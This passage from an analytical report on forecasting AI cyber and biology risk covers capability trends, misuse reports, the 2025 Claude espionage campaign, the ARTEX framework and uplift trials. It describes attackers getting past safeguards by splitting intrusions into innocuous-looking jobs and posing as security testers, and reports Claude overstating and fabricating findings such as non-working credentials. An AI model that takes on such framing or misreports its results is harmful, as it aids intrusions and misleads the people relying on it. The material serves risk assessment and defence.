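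This matters for early warning because the waits in the table describe averages over many tasks. If an agent either nearly always or nearly never succeeds at a particular attack, the average can rise slowly for years while that attack goes from impossible to reliable in a single release. The Firefox test came close to this. Under the constant-hazard model, raising the success rate from 0.8 to 72.4 percent takes 3.9 doublings, or 14 to 18 months, but the actual increase took about two months.

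### Forecasting rare successes from a small sample

Time horizons describe how models improve from one release to the next. Developers also need to know how an existing model will behave when the public uses it far more than testers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this problem for requests for dangerous information. A thousand test requests may produce no harmful answer, but people send widely used models billions of requests a day, and some unusual wording may produce one.

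Each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a small set of requests and extrapolated from the ten highest to much larger sets. Their method uses extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of success, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by a third again, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then work about once in 60 tries, although none of the original 1,000 was likely to work.

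Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on two Claude models and their untuned base versions, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

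A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding whether to investigate but large for estimating the cost of an attack, because the cost per success would be wrong by the same factor. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test set, but a determined attacker learns from refusals and changes approach.

In principle, the same method could be applied to hacking, with targets in place of requests. A tester could measure an agent's success rate on 1,000 websites and estimate how the most exposed of 100,000 would fare. But most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues took a shortcut by reading the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model's calculations. Nobody can do this for an attack that takes thousands of actions, so the tester would have to run the agent repeatedly. If the agent succeeded once in 1,000 runs, observing a single success at AISI's $85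 a run would cost about $85,000 on average. Ben Asher and colleagues paid only about $11 a run in their first Firefox test, so the approach is more practical for writing exploits than for whole intrusions.

It also says nothing about the next model. An agent that cannot do something at all gives the method nothing to extrapolate from.

### Do dangerous abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, several researchers reported that language models seemed to acquire some abilities, including arithmetic, abruptly once they passed a certain size. If dangerous abilities emerge just as abruptly, testing weaker models gives little warning.

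In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a test accepts a five-digit answer only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump in the total score. The same happens with a long attack that needs every step to succeed. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. Larger tests also showed that small models sometimes succeeded where they had seemed to score zero.

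Later work found that some jumps in performance remained even when scoring gave partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then began to improve.

There is also a practical objection to calling the jumps a mirage. Smooth partial scores are useful to forecasters, but the damage comes when an attacker completes the whole task, such as stealing a company's files, and it is no smaller if the attacker's skill at each step improved gradually.

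Recent cyber tests partly support each side. On The Last Ones, step scores showed Opus 4.6's progress two months before any model completed the attack, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

The Firefox results fit their account less well. Partial credit did reveal Opus 4.6's ability earlier, but the rate of partial control also jumped between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. And Opus 4.8's many unfinished exploits suggest that finishing one required a separate skill, not just many small improvements.

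Scoring and small samples do not fully explain how quickly results on Zero Energy went from no successes to 11 out of 11, although the jump looks like a clear case of the scoring effect because the task has a single pass-or-fail check. Under the constant-hazard model, even a rise in the true success rate from 22 to 76 percent, about the smallest change that fits the results, would take about 2.5 doublings, or 9 to 12 months. The two AI models came out roughly three months apart.

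Averages over many tests, such as Epoch AI's combined measure of cyber ability, have been much steadier than results on individual tests. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident that models will be much better at hacking in a year, but they can have little confidence about the month when a model will first complete a particular attack.

The best available hint about when AI will become reliable at a particular attack is probably whether a program can check success automatically. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where success is easy to check. Exploits are also easy to check. Most laboratory work in biology is much harder to check, so it would be a mistake to apply a doubling time of four months to it.

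### How past forecasts have fared

Published forecasts of cyber ability are scarce, and most of those that can be checked predicted progress that was too slow. AISI's 8-month doubling time was out of date within three months, and its prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy proved wrong before the year ended. Ben Asher and colleagues did better in March, writing that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last long. But they gave no date, so almost any rapid improvement would have made them right.

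Forecasts for software are more precise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long forecast AI progress, predicted that the best 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Only weeks later, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative.

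That verdict now looks premature, because the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to Cotra's original estimate. The comparison is rough. The new tasks are harder and the figure covers only public models, both of which would make progress look slower than it was. Still, Cotra's range was wide enough to remain plausible after a surprising start to the year, unlike AISI's single trend line.

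Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. This affects every other forecast because faster research could shorten the doubling times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

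Other forecasts have been too fast, at least for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart, and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts imply, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. The commentary on METR's investigation looks instead at the speed-up of research, and finds that it was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

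The complaint has more support as a claim about the level of ability than about its growth. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, when METR estimated from its tests that the best public models could handle tasks of a day or more. But OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and by October they succeeded on 35 percent of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

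Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of software. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while real work depends on unwritten context. Writing an exploit on one's own computer resembles METR's tasks, and forecasts based on those tasks have tended to underestimate AI progress on it. Moving through an unfamiliar company's network is more like real work, so the same forecasts may overestimate progress there.

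### Too few long tasks

All these forecasts rest on a small number of long tasks. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five. AISI had six, the longest being 12 hours. METR found that its estimates of how long untimed tasks take were usually within a factor of four of the true length. A fourfold error equals two doublings, or seven to nine months of progress.

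A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR excluded the tasks it had made public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR attributed most of the difference to a few optimisation tasks of a kind the model is good at. The 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At current doubling times, horizons would take 13 to 17 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

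The problem gets worse as models improve, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly every task, horizons of 20 and 200 hours fit the results about equally well. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours on its older task collection are unreliable. When AISI lifts its computing cap, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon.

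High reliability is hard to measure. METR does not report 99 percent time horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible because of a mistake in its design, even a perfect model would score 98 percent.

Longer tests are slow to build. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or about eight weeks for ten specialists working full time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would be halfway to the next doubling by then.

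## Attempted misuse as a warning sign

Attackers are already trying existing models on real targets while testers build longer tasks. These attempts reveal intent and access, which tests cannot. They are weaker evidence than tests of how well a model performs, because the public learns only of attempts that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

### How misuse comes to light

AI developers can read what an attacker asked a model to do. Automatic filters flag suspicious requests, and investigators then look for patterns across an account's history. But a developer usually can't see the victim's network, so it may not know whether a stolen password worked or what the attacker went on to do by hand. It also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models, or with open-weight models on their own machines.

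Security agencies and companies start from the victim. They collect incident reports and logs, scan the internet for the control panels of attack software, and set up decoy computers that no honest user would visit. Amazon's decoys recorded the activity of AI agents for about a month in autumn 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). AI involvement is hard to detect this way because a command sent by an agent looks much like one typed by a person. In one case, the security company Sophos (2026) had unusually direct evidence because the attacker's software was still on a device it could examine. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

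Published reports usually describe a few selected cases and leave out the victims' names, the number of attempts the company blocked and, necessarily, the number it missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse". Choosing cases this way is sensible for alerting other defenders, but the cases don't show how common such misuse is.

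A report may contain any of four signals, which support different conclusions:

| Signal | Evidence for | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt | Intent and access | Whether the model helped |
| A partial success | The model did some of the work against a real target | Whether the attacker could have managed without it |
| A repeated method | Several attackers find the approach worthwhile | How often it works |
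| Spread from skilled to unskilled users | The AI supplies skill that the user lacks | How many such users there are |

A single attempt at misuse is a weaker warning sign than repeated use of a method or its spread to unskilled users, since people try many things that don't work. Repeated use means more because criminals tend to drop methods that don't pay. Spread to unskilled users matters most for the number of future attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes an early example, a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware that AI had written.

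### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of partial success came a month later, in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

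The attackers had built software that split each intrusion into small jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like ordinary security work, and the attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation. The deception worked on individual requests, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers.

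The 80 to 90 percent figure mentioned earlier is Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. The operator's share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 percent. These percentages don't measure the operator's importance, because the operation depended on those few decisions. Anthropic's estimate also seems to leave out building the attack software.

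During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check every claim, so each success took more work. Anthropic considered these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that let defenders check their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic itself reported that the toolkit consisted mainly of standard open-source programs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the threat, because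 it sells AI for cyber defence.

Anthropic's summary first said that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It has answered the complaint about evidence only indirectly, by including technical indicators in its September 2026 report on other groups. Outsiders cannot confirm the figure of 80 to 90 percent without independent access to the records. For early warning, though, the exact share matters less than whether other attackers could use the same method.

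### The 832 banned accounts

A single case can't show how misuse is changing. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3 percent) had used Claude to develop malware, which is preparatory work, while only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it for lateral movement, which is spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

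This pattern fits the earlier distinction between work an attacker can retry in private and work where a mistake can alert the defender. But it may have a simpler explanation. If Anthropic bans an account while its user is still writing malware, that account can never appear in the data as one used to move through a network.

The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second, while the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. The group behind the espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The group stood out because it used software that let the AI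 carry out one technique after another without waiting for a person.

#### Selection effects

The 832 accounts are the banned ones whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, so they are not a random sample of attackers. They probably include too many busy users and too few cautious ones. One person may also have had several accounts. The study covers only Claude, so it would miss anything an attacker did after switching to another company's model.

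A change in Anthropic's methods could also have produced some of the rise. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025, around the start of the study's second half, and then expanded its detection and improved its filters for cyberattacks. It may well have become better at catching dangerous users just as their share rose.

The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 in the first half to about 1.28 in the second. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to increase about 2.5 times to explain the whole change. That is a large improvement for six months, but not an impossible one.

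Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They argue that there was also a real change, because more users asked for help with work inside a network, such as listing its accounts or copying data out automatically, while requests to develop tools became less common. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from the same filters. A rise in attacks reported by victims would be more convincing, because victims can notice attacks without relying on Anthropic.

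### Reports by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google drew less alarming conclusions from their own data. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious accounts since February 2024. It concluded that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, after finding that state-linked hackers used Gemini mainly for research, translation and help with code.

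By November 2025, Google had reported a new kind of malware that queries a language model while it runs. A Russian state-linked group had used one such program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program sent its queries to an open-weight Chinese model hosted online, so Google's filters for Gemini could not have stopped it. In February 2026, Google said it had still not seen state-linked groups make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

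These reports conflict less than they seem to. All three companies found that attackers mostly used known techniques, and they disagree mainly about how much of the work the AI did by itself. They also sell different products, and an agent that runs commands offers more opportunity for autonomous attacks than a chatbot does. The companies' totals can't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI counted 40 networks, each of which may contain many accounts, while Anthropic counted 832 accounts, and neither company gives the number of accounts it examined alongside its total.

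Anthropic's view became more alarming in September 2026, when it reported that the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one data theft, criminals collected login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The same combination of easy retries and an automatic check makes unreliable agents effective at writing exploits.

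### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much of what followed involved ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Its developer published it in July 2026 and described it as a tool for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that an FBI alert of November 13 found attackers had been misusing the program since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and people with minimal expertise could use the program. The most common models on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed were from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and did not visibly resist requests presented as security testing.

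On November 24, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that none of the weaknesses involved were new. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the warning extended the November alert from a single program to a class of programs.

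*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither the FBI nor CISA published a count with its warning, and the FBI named no victims. These statements are good evidence that such attacks are happening, since the agencies see victims' systems directly, but they can't show how quickly the attacks are growing.

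Businesses in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. Reports of leaks from cyberattacks stayed below 200 a month until June, then rose to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, an article by the news agency Jiji Press. There were 830 in the first 16 days of October.

### Counts without a denominator

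Calculating a success rate from a count of attacks requires knowing how many times the attackers tried. A few reports include both numbers, including iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the source of the table's last two rows. Vapor Panda is a Chinese espionage group, and ConnectWise is a software company whose backup customers were attacked through it.

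| Campaign | Targets | Known successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | About 17%, if that means five |
| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 | At least 9 | About 4% |

The true rates may be higher, because some victims may not know they are victims. Even so, the last two campaigns were worthwhile to the attackers at rates that would look harmless in a laboratory test.

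News reports easily confuse attempted attacks with successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins. Similarly, The Vanguard USA reports that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, nearly 16 times iAfrica's minimum. The most likely explanation is that someone changed "targeted" to "breached".

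#### How one attack becomes many reports

The number of reports depends on more than the number of attacks:

reports = attacks × chance that the victim notices × reports per attack

If attacks increase by half, the chance of noticing one also increases by half, and each noticed attack leads to twice as many reports, the number of reports grows 4.5-fold. That is close to the jump in Japan, where daily reports went from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

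The number of reports per attack matters in Japan because a break-in at one service provider can force all its customers to report. ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026), a list of leaks at publicly traded Japanese companies and their subsidiaries, has 85 disclosures for the first full week of November. Of these, 56 came through a single email delivery service, and only 18 were separate incidents that did not involve a shared supplier.

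A count by the Tokyo firm MM Research Institute also suggests a smaller rise. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that the firm counted 454 leaks from January to September, 49 percent more than a year earlier, and a total of 485 by October 13. The firm's daily rate in early October was therefore about 40 percent above its average for the year so far, while the commission's was five times its September rate. The firm may have been slower to record new cases, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the commission's jump came from something other than new attacks.

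Announcement dates can also mislead. Mynavi News' *【一覧】焼肉きんぐ、第一生命、佐川急便……9月末から相次いだ不正アクセスを整理* (2026) notes that a cluster of announcements does not prove a cluster of attacks, since a company may take a long time to discover and investigate a break-in. News of other victims may also have prompted companies to check their own systems. Attacks in Japan almost certainly did increase, because both counts were already rising before October. How much of the increase was due to AI is unknown, because the commission's figures don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

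#### A count that fell

British figures, by contrast, fell. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *NCSC* (2025). ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives only 80 for the following year. These figures don't necessarily mean that serious attacks fell by more than half while AI models were becoming much better at hacking.

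But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency's head had described the rate as fairly steady at four a week since October. That would be about 100 incidents in those six months alone. The figures can't all be right under the same definition, so neither the rise in earlier years nor the apparent fall reliably shows the trend.

### Which signals came first

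The best warning of what happened in autumn 2026 was that attackers had already used the same method. When Anthropic described the espionage campaign in November 2025, it noted that the attackers had mostly combined standard tools, so the approach could spread quickly. Eight months later, ARTEX packaged the same approach for anyone to download, and the NCSC dated the marked rise it reported to two months after that. The lead time between the warning and the harm was about ten months. The toolkit's lack of originality, which critics correctly pointed out, was a reason to expect imitators.

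The spread of AI misuse to unskilled users was also a useful warning sign. The ransomware seller of August 2025 was an isolated case, but a year later the FBI described attackers with minimal expertise running several operations at once. The study of banned accounts, published in June 2026, also pointed towards more use of AI inside victims' networks. PROMPTSTEAL was a better clue that the attackers would mostly use other companies' models, which the study could not show.

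Tests of the most capable models were less helpful because they drew attention to new flaws, difficult exploits and well-protected networks. Most of the autumn's attackers instead relied on default or leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and poorly protected connections between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. In its September report, Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The open-weight model GLM-5.2's strong start on The Last Ones was more relevant, because many real targets have weaknesses so simple that the early steps are enough.

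Official forecasts had a mixed record. In 2025, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. It was right to expect more attacks on familiar weaknesses, though many of these were careless settings and passwords rather than missing fixes. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The autumn's attacks were highly automated but technically simple, so whether that forecast held depends on what counts as "advanced".

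None of these signals was enough to predict the month. The timing depended partly on when one developer chose to publish a program, and copies kept circulating after the developer withdrew it in October. Anthropic had a similar experience a year earlier. Its tests had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months, yet the company was still struck by how quickly attackers used them at scale.

### Scoring near misses

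Most of these incidents did limited damage, so analysts need a way to judge how close each came to something worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced the same problem since the 1970s. Reactor accidents are too rare to learn from by counting them, so since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has scored lesser events instead. In outline, the method goes as follows:

1. Analysts start from what actually happened and treat every part that failed as having failed.
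2. They take the remaining safety systems and estimate each one's chance of failing when needed.
3. They calculate the probability that enough of these would also have failed to damage the reactor's core.

The result is the conditional core damage probability. Suppose a pump fails and two backups remain, with failure chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 100. If they fail independently and the core is safe as long as either works, the probability is 1 in 5,000. The commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Nothing had yet leaked through the cavity, but the commission estimated that the fault had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

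The method could fix a weakness in the usual formula for cyber risk, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues rejected multiplication because a user who builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero for impact, and so zero overall. They add the parts instead, which gives such users a score above zero, but a total of 56 is not a probability. A conditional probability avoids both problems. If analysts thought there was a 20 percent chance that this user would deploy the malware, and a 5 percent chance that it would then do serious damage, the score would be 1 percent.

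The inputs are hard to estimate. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and the law requires reactor operators to report serious faults. But victims of cyberattacks often don't know what happened, and AI developers know only about the misuse they detect. For Vapor Panda, the published figures would put the chance of breaching a target at either 4 percent or about 70 percent, depending on which news report is right. Errors of that size matter less for a rough ranking than for a precise score, and the commission's two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000.

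Attackers also adapt, unlike equipment. The commission's models allow for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables two pumps at once, but an intruder who meets a strong defence will look for a weaker one. Defence failure rates measured from last year's attacks may therefore be too low for next year's.

The method must also account for repetition. A fault at a reactor mainly endangers that plant and others of the same design, whereas thousands of people can copy a working attack. An attack with a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage looks minor by itself, but if 200 attackers repeat it independently, the chance that at least one causes serious damage is about 87 percent.

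## What stands between a capability and real harm

An AI model's ability is only one of the things an attacker needs. To turn it into harm, the attacker also needs:

1. access to a model that has the ability, without safeguards that block its use
2. a way into the target, such as a stolen password
3. enough skill to choose a target, direct the model and notice its mistakes
4. a way to avoid defenders, or to finish before they respond
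5. a motive strong enough to justify the effort and the risk of prison
6. a way to make money from the attack or cause the intended damage

For a biological attack, materials, equipment and a laboratory take the place of the way in.

### The limiting step

Progress on one of these conditions may do little to help an attack succeed if another condition is still unlikely to be met. Suppose a criminal has an 80 percent chance of breaking into a company's network and, once inside, a 5 percent chance of collecting a ransom. The chance of payment is then 4 percent. A tool that made the break-in certain would raise it only to 5 percent, while a tool that raised the chance of collecting a ransom from 5 to 50 percent would raise it to 40 percent.

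A model that speeds up one task helps criminals more when that task takes up more of their working time. If a gang of fraudsters spends 5 of every 100 hours writing messages, a model that writes them instantly lets the gang commit about 5 percent more fraud in the same time. If writing takes 80 of the 100 hours, the gang can commit five times as much.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason known cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI's main effect will be to ease this shortage.

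It is less clear whether AI also replaces the skill of directing it. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. A contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the result is consistent with the test by Wiz Research and Irregular, in which agents did worse when they had to look for targets themselves.

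### The 2025 critique of cyber tests

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued that researchers were measuring what language models could do and treating the result as a measure of risk. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Testing a model identifies the hazard but only partly shows how often it will occur, because attackers may have no use for the ability.

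Four questions have been proposed for judging whether attackers will adopt a capability. Does it cut their costs, let them attack many more targets, reduce the skill they need, or help them evade defences? Three more questions concern the damage: how capable and ill-intentioned the likely users are, whether the capability makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

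Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during ordinary work, without mentioning any malicious purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to help with 90 to 99 percent of them and answered 33 to 55 percent correctly. The same models had complied with only 8 to 34 percent of an older set of openly criminal requests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots made people who already knew what they were doing somewhat faster, but did not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack.

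Lukošiūtė and Swanda also described two feared abilities that had done little visible harm. The first was the use of adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make a computer misidentify them. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, and researchers have shown that such images could in principle fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the technique to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. The second was phishing, which did not surge after ChatGPT's release.

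Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued that researchers cannot study everything and need some way to choose, though they accepted that their list of factors was incomplete. They were replying to the objection that testers should track all abilities as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will want.

They also said they would worry more about a much more accurate open-weight model with no safety training, or about software that automated the work of a ransomware attack after the break-in, especially if anyone could download it.

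### RAND's tests of novices and agents

The research organisation RAND has since tested whether AI lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading 2025 chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. All attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end.

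The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it. Most of the differences in completed attacks were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first steps, which suggests that the chatbots helped them more with starting than with finishing. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had requests refused, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-up requests.

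RAND then tried the same challenges with the agent Claude Code instead of people using chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the trial's participants had been given eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and intervened mainly when a program froze.

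In one case, an AI model used the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. An incomplete attack can therefore make the next one easier if the defender does not clean up after it.

The agent used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a month after the trial ended and three months before RAND published the results, so the trial's finding that AI gave little help was already out of date by then. The comparison does not show whether the better model or the agent software made the difference, because both changed at once.

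Sperisen and colleagues retested the challenges without recruiting new novices, so their claim that unskilled people can now complete these attacks is an inference. The inference is plausible because the instructions needed no expertise, but a novice would also have to find a worthwhile target, which the researchers supplied. The simulated systems also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need.

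### Which parts of the critique still hold

Much of what Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote about the state of the threat is now out of date. They thought building a useful hacking agent took great skill, but anyone can now install Claude Code or download ARTEX. They saw little sign that attackers were widely adopting AI, but by autumn 2026 the FBI and the NCSC were warning about widespread automated attacks. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first ransomware attack conducted entirely by agents.

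Their general argument has held up better. A free program that automates attacks was close to what they had said would raise the risk considerably. Its effects came mainly from lower costs, larger scale and less need for skill, three of the four reasons they gave for adoption.

One of their questions about damage was less useful. They treated the lack of new kinds of attack as a reason for less concern, but an old method can do much more harm when thousands of people can use it cheaply. Their "moderate" rating was reasonable for chatbots in early 2025, but attackers used agents in a major espionage campaign later that year. An assessment like this needs an expiry date because its answers can change as quickly as the models do.

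### The laboratory trial

The best evidence for biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use the internet either with leading AI models (77 people) or without AI (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off.

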